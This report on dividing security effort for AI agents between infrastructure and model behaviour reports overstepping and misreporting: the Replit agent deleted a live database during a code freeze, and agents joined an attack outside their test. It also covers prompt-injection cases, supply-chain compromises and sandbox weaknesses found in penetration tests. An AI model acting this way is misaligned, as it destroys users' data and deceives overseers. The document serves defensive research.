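# How security effort is divided between infrastructure and model behaviour when organisations deploy AI agents

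## What are the two kinds of security work, and what would misallocation mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer mail, query databases and make payments. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, so a wrong choice can delete a database before anyone notices the mistake.

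Organisations that deploy agents divide their security effort between two broad kinds of work. Infrastructure hardening makes the containers, software packages, networks and host machines around the model harder to break into or out of. Work on model-behaviour threats addresses harm that occurs because the model chose an action, whether or not an attacker prompted it. Permission controls, which limit what an agent may do with valid access, fall between the two, and much of the dispute over how to divide the effort arises because people classify these controls differently.

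### The layers of a deployment

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. A gateway checks that the sender is allowed to talk to the agent. The program around the model, often called the harness, then assembles a prompt from the request, the agent's standing instructions, stored memory such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model reads the prompt and returns text. If the text contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a step limit.

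Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. The model takes the place of an untrusted user, and the harness takes the place of the kernel, the core software that controls which requests reach the machine. An operating system keeps one program's memory apart from another's, but all four agents they examined put trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same list. Security rules written into the prompt are just text in that list, and later text can override them.

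The remaining layers are much like those of any other software. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof that the agent may act. A container is a common form of sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. It packages the program and restricts its access to files and processes. Dependencies are packages and extensions written by others. The network carries traffic to outside systems.

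The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, sets out controls for most of these layers in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Docker's *How to Secure AI Agents* and a guide from the security vendor Aikido add detail on tools, credentials and dependencies.

| Layer | What it does | What securing it involves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action | Training against hostile text; an order of precedence among conflicting instructions | Frontier Model Forum |
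| Harness | Builds prompts, runs tool calls, keeps memory | Logging and checking each action; detectors for hostile text | Frontier Model Forum |
| Tools | Carry out actions, such as sending mail or running a query | Admitting only vetted tools; reviewing their descriptions as well as their code | Docker |
| Credentials | Give access to other systems | A separate identity for each agent; short-lived keys that cover one task | Docker, Aikido |
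| Container | Limits the files and processes within reach | Turning isolation on; narrowing file access | Frontier Model Forum |
| Dependencies | Supply other people's code | Fixing exact versions; signed manifests; curated registries | Aikido |
| Network | Connects the agent to other systems | Rules on where data may go | Frontier Model Forum |

The Forum separates controls that work the same way every time from those that only make an attack less likely to succeed. A network rule blocks a forbidden address on every attempt. Training and detectors reduce how often hostile text succeeds, but some still gets through. Even the container is less reliable than its place in the table suggests. The security company Sophos reports that most harnesses ship with sandboxing switched off and that agents have escaped from sandboxes several times.

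Infrastructure and behaviour overlap in an agent's dependencies. A supply-chain compromise is an attack through a package, tool server or extension that the agent or its developers install. Such an attack brings hostile code into any software, but in an agent, as the Forum points out, a tool's output also goes directly into the text that the model reads, so one compromised component can both run code and steer the model's next choice.

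### Harm from what the model chooses

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, Texas A&M University, 2026) sorts publicly reported incidents by the reason the agent's action did harm. Five of its categories matter most here.

The best-known model-behaviour problem is prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a case from September 2025, when researchers at the security firm Noma typed instructions into the description field of an ordinary sales-enquiry form. The text sat in a Salesforce customer database until an employee asked an AI agent to process the enquiry. The agent processed it and also sent customer data to an outside server. That server's domain had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars, but it was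 still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The case was a demonstration, so it does not count as realised harm, which requires a real party to suffer a real consequence.

Harm can also arise with nobody trying to cause it. In a no-attacker incident, an agent does damage while carrying out its assigned task and nobody is trying to misuse it. Wang and colleagues give examples that cover the other four categories:

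- Wrong target: Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a routine command for tearing down cloud systems, and took down the live systems of DataTalks.Club.
- Authority nobody checks: coding agents published internal screenshots in public code repositories under employees' accounts. A human process would have asked someone to confirm first.
- Leaving the assigned scope: in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation looked for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company outside the test.
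- Ignoring an explicit rule: a user told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant compressed its stored context, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200.

Some incidents are hard to label. For example, it is debatable whether a model "ignores" a rule that has dropped out of the text it can read. Where two causes fitted, Wang and colleagues' labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they used unchecked authority only when nothing else fitted. A second, blind labelling of the 72 incidents in which harm occurred used the same written definitions but assigned a different cause in 17 of them, nearly a quarter.

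### Why permissions belong to neither side

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The Frontier Model Forum lists it among infrastructure-level practices, next to sandboxing. Wang and colleagues count unchecked authority among the causes of an agent's harmful action, next to injected instructions. The Forum's grouping makes sense because a database account that cannot delete records is ordinary software, like a firewall, and behaves the same way whatever a prompt says. The other grouping makes sense because the restriction guards against a choice the model might make with credentials somebody deliberately gave it, which no firewall or patch addresses.

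Snoeck's *Sandboxes Are Not Security* gives the clearest examples. An agent inside a sound sandbox can still use valid credentials to delete the production table, email every customer or start a hundred graphics processors on the company's cloud account, all without a break-in or an escape from the sandbox. Better training would make each of those choices less likely, but it wouldn't change what happens when the model makes one anyway. Permission controls limit the damage that a break-in or a bad decision can do.

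*Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (tianpan.co, 2026) disputes the separation. It argues that roles and approval prompts address the wrong question, because they settle whether an identity may touch a resource, while the worst thing a task can do depends on the environment it runs in. On this view, engineers should build permissions out of sandboxes, and a budget that lists containers and permissions separately counts the same work twice. The argument is strongest where engineers can give each task a disposable copy of everything it touches, and weaker where a task must use a live mailbox or payment account.

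### A hard case: the Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run business-software companies, spent nine days building an application on Replit, a platform where a coding agent makes software from plain-language requests. Around 18 July the agent deleted the application's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had told the agent eleven times in capital letters to leave the code alone. The agent was still working directly on live data because, without Lemkin's knowledge, development and the live site used the same database.

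Fortune (2025) reported that the agent said it had run unauthorised commands after "panicking" at empty query results. That explanation is poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but the restore function then worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor with AI-generated text, still describes the data loss as permanent. The company did lose its live data for a time, but the harm was smaller than the first accounts suggested.

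Which budget the deletion seems to support depends on how one sorts it.

Classified by its trigger, this is a no-attacker incident. Nobody stole a password, broke out of a container or planted an instruction, so a filter for injected text would have found nothing. A security team that defines its job as defence against adversaries could reasonably leave the case out of its budget and pass it to whoever is responsible for software quality.

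The deletion counts as a model decision if incidents are sorted by mechanism. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the launch announcement for a risk list from the software-security group OWASP, places it under "Rogue Agents", the entry for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The OECD monitor classes it as an AI incident because the AI system performed the destructive actions. This classification supports spending on training, behavioural tests and monitoring, or on a different model.

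The incident was a permissions failure if it is classified by its fix. SaaStr called the agent's direct access to production data "the biggest issue", ahead of the broken freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised automatic separation of the development and production databases. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read a copy of the production data but cannot change the original. If the production credentials had been separate, the same bad decision would have destroyed test records instead.

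An experiment supports both the mechanism reading and the fix reading. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident offline as a repository under a code freeze, with a bug to fix and a test suite that wiped whatever database it ran against. When the tests shared the production database, current models wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, all 15 sessions kept their rows. Separating the databases was therefore enough to prevent the loss, but in some runs using a different model or product was also enough. GPT-5.6-luna, one of the OpenAI models they tested, wiped nothing in 60 repeated sessions with the database still shared, and two commercial coding products asked for permission before going further. The rebuild only approximates the incident, because its harmful step is an ordinary test run, whereas SaaStr described destructive commands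 that followed empty queries.

Replit's repair also went beyond changing credentials. Masad said, according to TechTarget, that the agent had lacked "the proper internal docs", so Replit changed the harness to give it access to them and stop it misinforming users about recovery. Replit also added a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. The agent can still alter the structure of the development database, such as by removing a column. When the user publishes, Replit applies these changes to production, but it first flags any that could remove data and asks for approval, so protection still depends partly on the user reading the warning.

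Amazon has had a similar dispute. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that its Kiro coding tool caused a cloud outage in 2025 by choosing to delete and recreate an environment. They also cite Amazon's reply that misconfigured access controls were to blame. Both explanations can be true. Such a case would count towards the model layer in a catalogue sorted by mechanism and towards access in one sorted by fix, so a tally of causes depends partly on how the compiler classifies incidents.

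### What misallocation means, and who alleges it

Security effort is misallocated if moving some of it from one kind of control to another would lower expected loss at no extra cost. Expected loss is the sum of every possible loss, each multiplied by its probability. The test is whether the next hour or dollar would prevent more loss if spent on a different control. For example, an organisation misallocates an engineer's week if it assigns the week to container settings when narrowing database credentials would prevent more loss.

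A lopsided budget can still be well allocated. Some controls are cheap, so closing a gap that causes most of the harm may take little money. Other harms may have no effective control yet, so spending more on them would achieve little. Incident counts are also ambiguous. A low number of container escapes might mean that escapes are a minor danger, or that existing spending on prevention is working.

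Three claims about the current division compete.

The argument that infrastructure gets too much effort begins with the fact that an agent can do serious harm without breaking out of its container. Snoeck complains that the industry has settled on sandboxes as its answer, which Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and others all sell. The Frontier Model Forum says existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for agents that act outside their intended scope, but that these frameworks remain relevant to the infrastructure itself. Neither calls for cuts to infrastructure spending. Snoeck's examples all involve valid credentials, so they are at least as good an argument for tighter access as for more work on the model.

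The opposite claim is that the model layer gets too much effort. In *AI Agents Don't Create Your Security Problems. They Inherit Them*, Poizner (2026) argues that discussion of prompt injection and model security focuses largely on the wrong problem. In his firm's tests at financial, technology and healthcare companies, he writes, most exploitable risk came from weaknesses the agents inherited, such as service accounts with excessive rights, interfaces built for human traffic and poorly divided networks. Ordinary software stops when it is denied access, whereas an agent tries other routes. Staff with broad access also learn which systems to leave alone, but an agent doesn't know those unwritten rules. Poizner publishes no counts, and his firm sells the kind of testing he recommends. Pirch and colleagues make a milder version of the claim in academic work. They say that prompt injection has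 dominated research, while established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the flaws they found. They also conclude that some agent capabilities remain insecure by design, and their study excludes coding agents such as Replit's.

Poizner's first priority is identity and access management. He treats it as part of the infrastructure, but in the terms used here it is a permission control, so a company that followed his advice would spend first on permissions.

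Others say the real gap is that too little effort goes to the permissions between infrastructure and model. NHIMG, a group concerned with the accounts that software uses, wants organisations to treat containment and authorisation as separate controls, because a sandbox does nothing about a valid token that grants too much access. Curity, which sells identity software, finds that inherited access was common to a set of incidents that includes Replit's and a similar deletion at PocketOS, a supplier of rental-car software, which caused a 30-hour outage. Both have a professional interest in this conclusion. Wang and colleagues, who have no such product to sell, also recommend keeping production credentials out of an agent's reach and requiring a person to approve destructive commands and payments. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin drew the same lesson, that anyone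 using an agent must be completely sure what data it can touch.

The difficulty with this view is that useful agents need real access. The Frontier Model Forum notes that granting permissions for one task and then revoking them works badly for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day. Least privilege also removes only the access that a task does not need, so an agent that emails customers can still send them the wrong message.

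## What do incident records show about the causes of harm?

Incident records are the most direct evidence of where harm from agents begins. Researchers published two large catalogues of incidents in the autumn of 2026. Most of the real damage in one involved no attacker, while attacks and misuse account for somewhat more of the damage than accidents do in the other. The results probably differ because the two groups used different criteria for including incidents. Those criteria also prevent either catalogue from showing whether infrastructure or model behaviour deserves more effort.

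### Demonstrated attacks and real accidents

Wang and colleagues built their catalogue, ROGUE-AI, by having AI agents search the web for agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. An event qualified if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. The search produced 253 incidents, and other agents then checked each one against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own account of the failure. They verified 244 incidents, 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven stayed unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a report that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

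Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 met the study's further conditions, and only 29 of these are documented by news stories alone. The table gives the causes of the 199 incidents, with a separate column for the 72 that involved realised harm. The last figure in that column is 72 minus the sum of the other rows.

| Why the agent's action did harm | All 199 incidents | 72 with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
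| It followed instructions planted in content (prompt injection) | 82 | 2 |
| It used authority that nobody checked | 27 | 21 |
| It left its assigned scope | 27 | 10 |
| It acted on the wrong target | 25 | 23 |
| It ignored an explicit rule | 8 | 7 |
| It relied on a malicious or altered component (21), stated false facts (6), made an error worse while recovering (2) or gave in to persuasion (1) | 30 | 9 |

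Anyone who ranked threats by the first column would put prompt injection far ahead of everything else, at 41% of incidents. In the second column it almost disappears. The reason is that 89 of the 199 incidents are attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products. An adversary features in 88 of those, and 76 are prompt injection. Among the 72 incidents with realised harm, 62 had no attacker at all. (The remaining 38 incidents are 28 from developers' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.)

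Researchers choose what to attack in their published demonstrations, so these cases show what is possible but are weak evidence of what is common. The realised-harm column is also biased, towards damage that is easy to notice. The most frequent damage there was data loss, in 32 of the 72 incidents, and an owner tends to notice when a database disappears. Data theft is much harder to notice because the original stays where it was. Disclosure of data was the harm in 44 of the 76 demonstrated injections but in only 10 of the 72 real incidents. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of flaws, notes that security failures may go unreported because a company fixes them quietly or because the attacker remains undetected. The count of two therefore probably omits some successful injections, though nobody knows how many.

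Causes also vary with the kind of agent and the setting. Coding agents account for 21 of the 25 wrong-target incidents, and 21 of the 27 cases where an agent left its assigned scope occurred in developers' evaluations. Only five incidents involve customer-facing agents, so a company that uses agents mainly to answer customers can learn little about its own risks from these proportions.

### How firm are the labels?

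Language models assigned the causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each labelled the incidents from written definitions, and GPT-5.6-luna settled the 134 on which they differed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between the first two with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest (0.88) on who the adversary was, if there was one, and lowest (0.65) on whether an agent's decision caused the harm, one of the judgements that determine whether an incident enters the pool of 199.

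One of the human authors read 30 incidents chosen at random and agreed with the final cause and adversary labels in all of them. Blind relabelling of the 72 real incidents changed nearly a quarter of the cause labels, but only 6 of the labels for whether an attacker was present. Even if all 6 incidents had an attacker that the original labels missed, 56 of the 72 would still have none. The relabelling was not fully independent, because GPT-5.6-luna did it after settling disputes in the first round.

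Including the ten campaigns from threat reports, which Wang and colleagues keep separate from incidents with realised harm, would make more difference. If all ten did real damage, attackers would be behind 20 of 82 harmful incidents instead of 10 of 72, and a large majority would still involve no attacker.

### Why the counts are rising

ROGUE-AI contains 13 incidents with no attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59. These counts alone can't show that agents are becoming more accident-prone.

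*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) draws on epidemiology to explain that a raw incident count depends on how much people use AI systems (the exposure), how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. At the 2026 pace, the count of incidents with no attacker would reach about 92 by the end of the year, seven times the 2025 figure. If the use of agents also grew sevenfold and reporting habits stayed the same, each use was as risky as before.

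Growth in use doesn't easily explain why accidents rose so much faster than attacks, because both depend on how many agents are running. A change in reporting might explain it, for instance if journalists became more interested in agents' mistakes or companies became more willing to admit them. The no-attacker series also mixes real losses with test results. Of its 90 incidents, 28 involved no actual harm, and nearly all of those came from developers' evaluations.

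Low counts are just as hard to interpret. For its 2026 ranking of risks in language model applications, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with incident data for the first time. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says few clean exploits reach a public database because "teams fight injection hard".

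That may well be right, since current models resisted most of the published injection exploits that Wang and colleagues rebuilt. But someone defending the container budget could make the same argument about the few reported escapes, so low counts don't show which budget a company should cut.

### A catalogue with a different balance

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and a wider range of events. The search covered 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidates to 487 records, each with a source and a word-for-word quotation. One person made or settled the initial labels, and another checked them all while able to see them, so there is no measure of how often two people working separately would agree. The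 paper also declares that its authors' employer sells security products for agents.

The table sorts the same 487 records in two ways.

| Sorted by | Group | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it became public | Attack, misuse or attempt observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| | Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| | Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| | Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
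| Part the AI played | The agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| | The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 |
| | A person acted on the AI's output | 36 | 31 |
| | The source only drew out a response | 2 | 0 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating this share as the risk of running an agent, because it mainly reflects how many disclosures and demonstrations they collected. Among the 336 records where a generative system acted, 24% involve realised harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of those records, none with realised harm. Without the ten largest sources, the share rises to 40%.

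The same problem weakens a finding about autonomy that appears to support approval controls. Realised harm appears in 54% of those records when the agent was fully autonomous, and in only 8% when it was an assistant or needed approval for important steps. But most of the assistant records are disclosed flaws and demonstrations, whereas many of the fully autonomous ones are real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues used the full registry and gave each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure types, the share with realised harm ranged from 34% to 45%, with assistants at 42% and fully autonomous systems at 45%. The adjustment is rough because it relies on a handful of cases in which agents needed approval, but it removes most of the difference.

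The full registry contains 92 harmful records of attack or misuse and 87 of failure without an adversary. However, 43 of those 87 failures involve physical machines, such as self-driving vehicles, that have no generative model, so they are not agent incidents in the sense used here. Excluding these and the records in which no agent acted leaves 81 harmful records, of which 44 are attacks or misuse, 34 are failures without an adversary and 3 are disclosures or demonstrations. Failures without an adversary therefore make up 42% of realised harm in the part of the registry that most resembles ROGUE-AI, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI itself.

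Differences in scope could explain much of this. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry includes misuse. A criminal's use of their own agent against a victim can therefore appear in the registry but not among the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI. The registry also covers 2022 to early September 2026, so it misses some of the period in which reports of incidents with no attacker were accumulating quickly.

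The claim that most harm from agents involves no attacker depends on whether one counts harm from criminals' own agents. A company worried about what its own agents will do has some reason to prefer ROGUE-AI's narrower scope. Both catalogues contain dozens of cases in which an agent did damage although nobody was trying to misuse it, and a security programme designed only to detect adversaries would miss all of them.

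The registry's 69 records with the AI system as the target come closest to the problems that infrastructure hardening addresses. In one, researchers found 11,908 working credentials, and the affected companies had to replace or revoke keys. Realised harm appears in 42% of these records and in 33% of those where the agent acted. These percentages can't be used to rank the two dangers, because each depends on how many demonstrations are in the group. The grouping is also uncertain, because Kumar and colleagues marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 of the 487 records.

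### Admission rules decide much of the answer

ROGUE-AI's pool of 199 incidents includes only those in which an action the agent chose caused harm. Wang and colleagues left out failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, which was sensible for a study of agents' decisions but means that the share of incidents involving a model's choice is 100% by design. A security team can use the pool to help decide which bad decisions to worry about, but not to judge whether bad decisions do more damage than break-ins.

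Other collections have similar limits. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports that users of AI coding tools posted on the software site GitHub. It rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud systems for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Accidents like this are unlikely to make the news, which suggests that ordinary accidents are far more common than catalogues built largely on published incident write-ups imply.

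However, Al Hasan and Biswas studied only harm during benign use, so their data cannot show how accidents compare with attacks. They also dropped six agent frameworks because the problem reports were mostly about the surrounding tools rather than the model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from the independent evaluator METR, is narrower still. It covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, so it excludes breaches such as the theft of a server password.

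The registry's largest gap is ordinary breaches, because it includes only incidents that involve a mechanism specific to agents. Suppose an attacker tricks an employee into revealing a password, logs in to the server that runs a company's agent and copies the customer records stored there. The agent played no part in the theft, and investigators would probably file it as credential theft. The registry might therefore never include the case, although better infrastructure or tighter access could have prevented the loss.

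*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) says the boundary between AI and ordinary security incidents remains hard to define, and cites earlier studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on the model, because the older methods are cheaper and more reliable. If that holds for agents, attackers favour the kinds of incident that agent catalogues tend to miss. An OWASP round-up of incidents from the first quarter of 2026 is consistent with this. According to SC Media, it found attackers exploiting weaknesses in identity, supply chains and the software that coordinates agents, with many of the risks coming from misconfiguration and excessive permissions. That supports spending on permissions at least as much as on infrastructure.

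*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski that sets bounds on a result without assuming anything about unreported cases. The same reasoning gives bounds on the share of incidents that had no attacker. Let *s* be that share among recorded incidents, and let *ρ* be the fraction of all incidents that went unreported. The true share lies between (1 − *ρ*)*s*, if every unreported incident had an attacker, and (1 − *ρ*)*s* + *ρ*, if none did.

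In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 72 incidents with realised harm had no attacker, so *s* is 0.86. If half of all such incidents went unreported, the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 93%. If more than about 42% went unreported, we can't be sure from the catalogue that most harmful incidents had no attacker. The extremes are unlikely, since accidents go unreported too, but it is quite plausible that this many incidents are missing.

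Incident reporting is probably patchy. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered cases of AI misbehaviour from posts on X, says that confidentiality may prevent developers inside companies from sharing transcripts. It also says that its cases probably lean towards behaviour dramatic enough to post about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations because they rely on media coverage.

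Differences in openness also distort incident counts, which, according to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, track who publishes rather than who gets attacked. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 came from recent system cards, the documents that Anthropic publishes about its models. A developer that published less would seem to have better-behaved agents. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or detect.

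### The facts that reports leave out

Better reporting would help only if the reports contained the right facts. Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts from universities and industry on what a report about a compromised agent should include. Their list is preliminary and rests on judgement, not on trials with real cases. It covers most of what an investigator would need to tell the layers apart:

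- The agent's messages, reasoning text, and reads and writes to memory, together with the origin of any outside data. These would help show whether planted text led to the action.
- The tools the agent could use and the ones it did use, with the exact inputs and responses. The experts want a similar pair of entries for autonomy: how much the design allowed, and how much the agent had when the incident happened.
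- The identity and login tokens behind each action, and the chain of people or agents who delegated the task. An agent working with an employee's full access raises different questions from one with its own limited account.
- The versions of tools, the other agents involved, the messages between them, and any effect on the operating system.

Public reports rarely include details of which tools an agent could access or whether controls worked. In the Agent Incident Registry, tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources give no information on whether a control worked. The registry therefore cannot show how often an agent had more access than its task required. This is a serious problem for the view that permissions are the real gap, although the view may be correct and many individual cases fit it.

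*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) attributes part of the problem to reliance on public data, which leaves out useful but sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. Wang and colleagues add that reports seldom give the model's version, its standing instructions or the tool output just before the harmful step. When they recreated incidents, 51 of the reported harms did not recur at first with current models, and 11 of those needed a product detail that the report had omitted.

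An investigator who relied on the agent's own account would often miss the harm. In 77 of 136 sessions where Gemini 3.5 Flash had caused harm, its final message omitted or denied it. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figure was 18 of 49.

Legal reporting requirements are limited. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromise alone does not trigger this duty. A company may therefore have nothing to report if an attacker took control of its agent but no listed harm followed. The Act also requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but that period could end before anyone recognises a slow attack. Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. They also note that the laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to only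 a handful of frontier developers.

Companies may voluntarily report more incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan from a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them.

### What a fair comparison would need

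Even complete incident reports would not be enough to compare infrastructure with model behaviour as causes of harm. Researchers would need to start with a group of organisations that run agents and record every loss connected with those agents, including the stolen passwords and server break-ins that now go into other databases. They would also need to know how much each organisation used its agents to calculate a rate of loss.

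Records of near misses matter too, since incident catalogues leave out escape attempts that a container blocked. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* recommends getting such data from the private audit records of organisations that deploy AI, instead of relying on public databases.

The size of each loss is just as important, because misallocation is judged by expected loss, not the number of incidents. The registry gives one record to an entire campaign, however many victims it had. Mengesha and colleagues found an extreme case of this in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. They searched it for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Most of the 12 described a single person or a safety test,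 so a few entries accounted for nearly all of the total.

Companies have reasons to resist this much disclosure. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worry that detailed reports would expose trade secrets and personal data, and that an attacker might cause an incident to force a competitor to reveal confidential information. They suggest keeping the full evidence separate from what a company discloses. Pustozerova and colleagues also point to European aviation, where rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and avoid punishing people who report.

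## How much harm comes through containers, dependencies and networks?

Nobody has a reliable total for the harm that comes through the systems around AI agents, partly because incident catalogues leave out most ordinary break-ins. The best evidence comes from security tests, official records of exploited flaws and one well documented incident at OpenAI. Attackers are already exploiting agent software, and weak isolation can turn one bad decision by a model into a breach of other people's data. There is much less evidence that attention to AI has crowded out basic security.

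### Weak isolation in two commercial products

In a penetration test, security staff attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on proprietary agent products in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews made commercial agents safer. They found much the same weaknesses in the commercial products as earlier research had found in open-source agents.

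The first product is an assistant that helps developers fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a repository's owner tags a bug report, the assistant reads the report, examines the code and proposes a fix. Using a copy isolated from the live service, the testers showed that anyone able to open a bug report could hide instructions in it that the owner would not see. Once the owner tagged the report, the assistant could run the attacker's code on its host machine.

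The attack began as prompt injection, but poor isolation made the consequences much worse. The container allowed a connection to an outside server that the testers controlled, and it gave them access to cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant. In a well-isolated container, the same hidden text might still have produced a bad repair, but it should not have exposed other people's code.

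The second product lets users assemble chatbot agents from ready-made tools and publish them. Its developers thought of it as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent, so they let users run any code. The container that ran this code did not limit outbound traffic and did little to restrict access to the host machine. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which an attacker could use to extend an attack. Files remained after a session ended, so one user might be able to read another's data.

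In the second product, the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the container. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A more cautious model might have refused, but it would not have fixed the product, because a debugging feature let users run their own code without involving the model.

Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what security measures they had taken before the tests, and learned that they had trusted the existing cloud systems because these already hosted other applications. Those applications offered a fixed set of functions, but an agent writes and runs new code in response to text from outside. The monitoring systems missed the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

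The findings show that formal reviews can miss basic isolation problems. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the tests harmed nobody. The testers had the first product's source code, although they believed a determined attacker could have succeeded without it.

Eykholt and colleagues doubt that telling developers to build more securely will help much, because agents touch more parts of a computer system than a typical developer knows how to protect. They want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call. If those become widely available, good isolation might take up only a small part of a security budget.

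### Malicious packages and flawed tools

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent use tools published by other people. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which proposes a gateway that checks agents' actions, collects several supply-chain cases from other publications. In one, the postmark-mcp package had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to steal email. A reviewer could have correctly approved any of the first 15, and an agent that updated automatically would still have installed the harmful version.

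Other dangers come from honest mistakes, such as CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in widely used MCP software that let attackers run code remotely. Its severity score of 9.6 out of 10 describes how bad an attack could be, not whether one happened.

Download counts are hard to interpret too. Kodathala reports about 47,000 downloads in three hours of sabotaged versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims could be far smaller.

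In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 28 of the 199 incidents occurred in tool servers, extensions and similar add-ons. Wang and colleagues attribute 17 of these to malicious or altered components. When they rebuilt incidents with current models, this cause produced harm more often than any other.

Better evidence of real attacks comes from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA adds a flaw when it has evidence that attackers have used it, and federal agencies then have a deadline for fixing it. Software for building and running agents appeared repeatedly in 2026:

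- Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, had flaws added in March, July and August, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) and two notices from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026).
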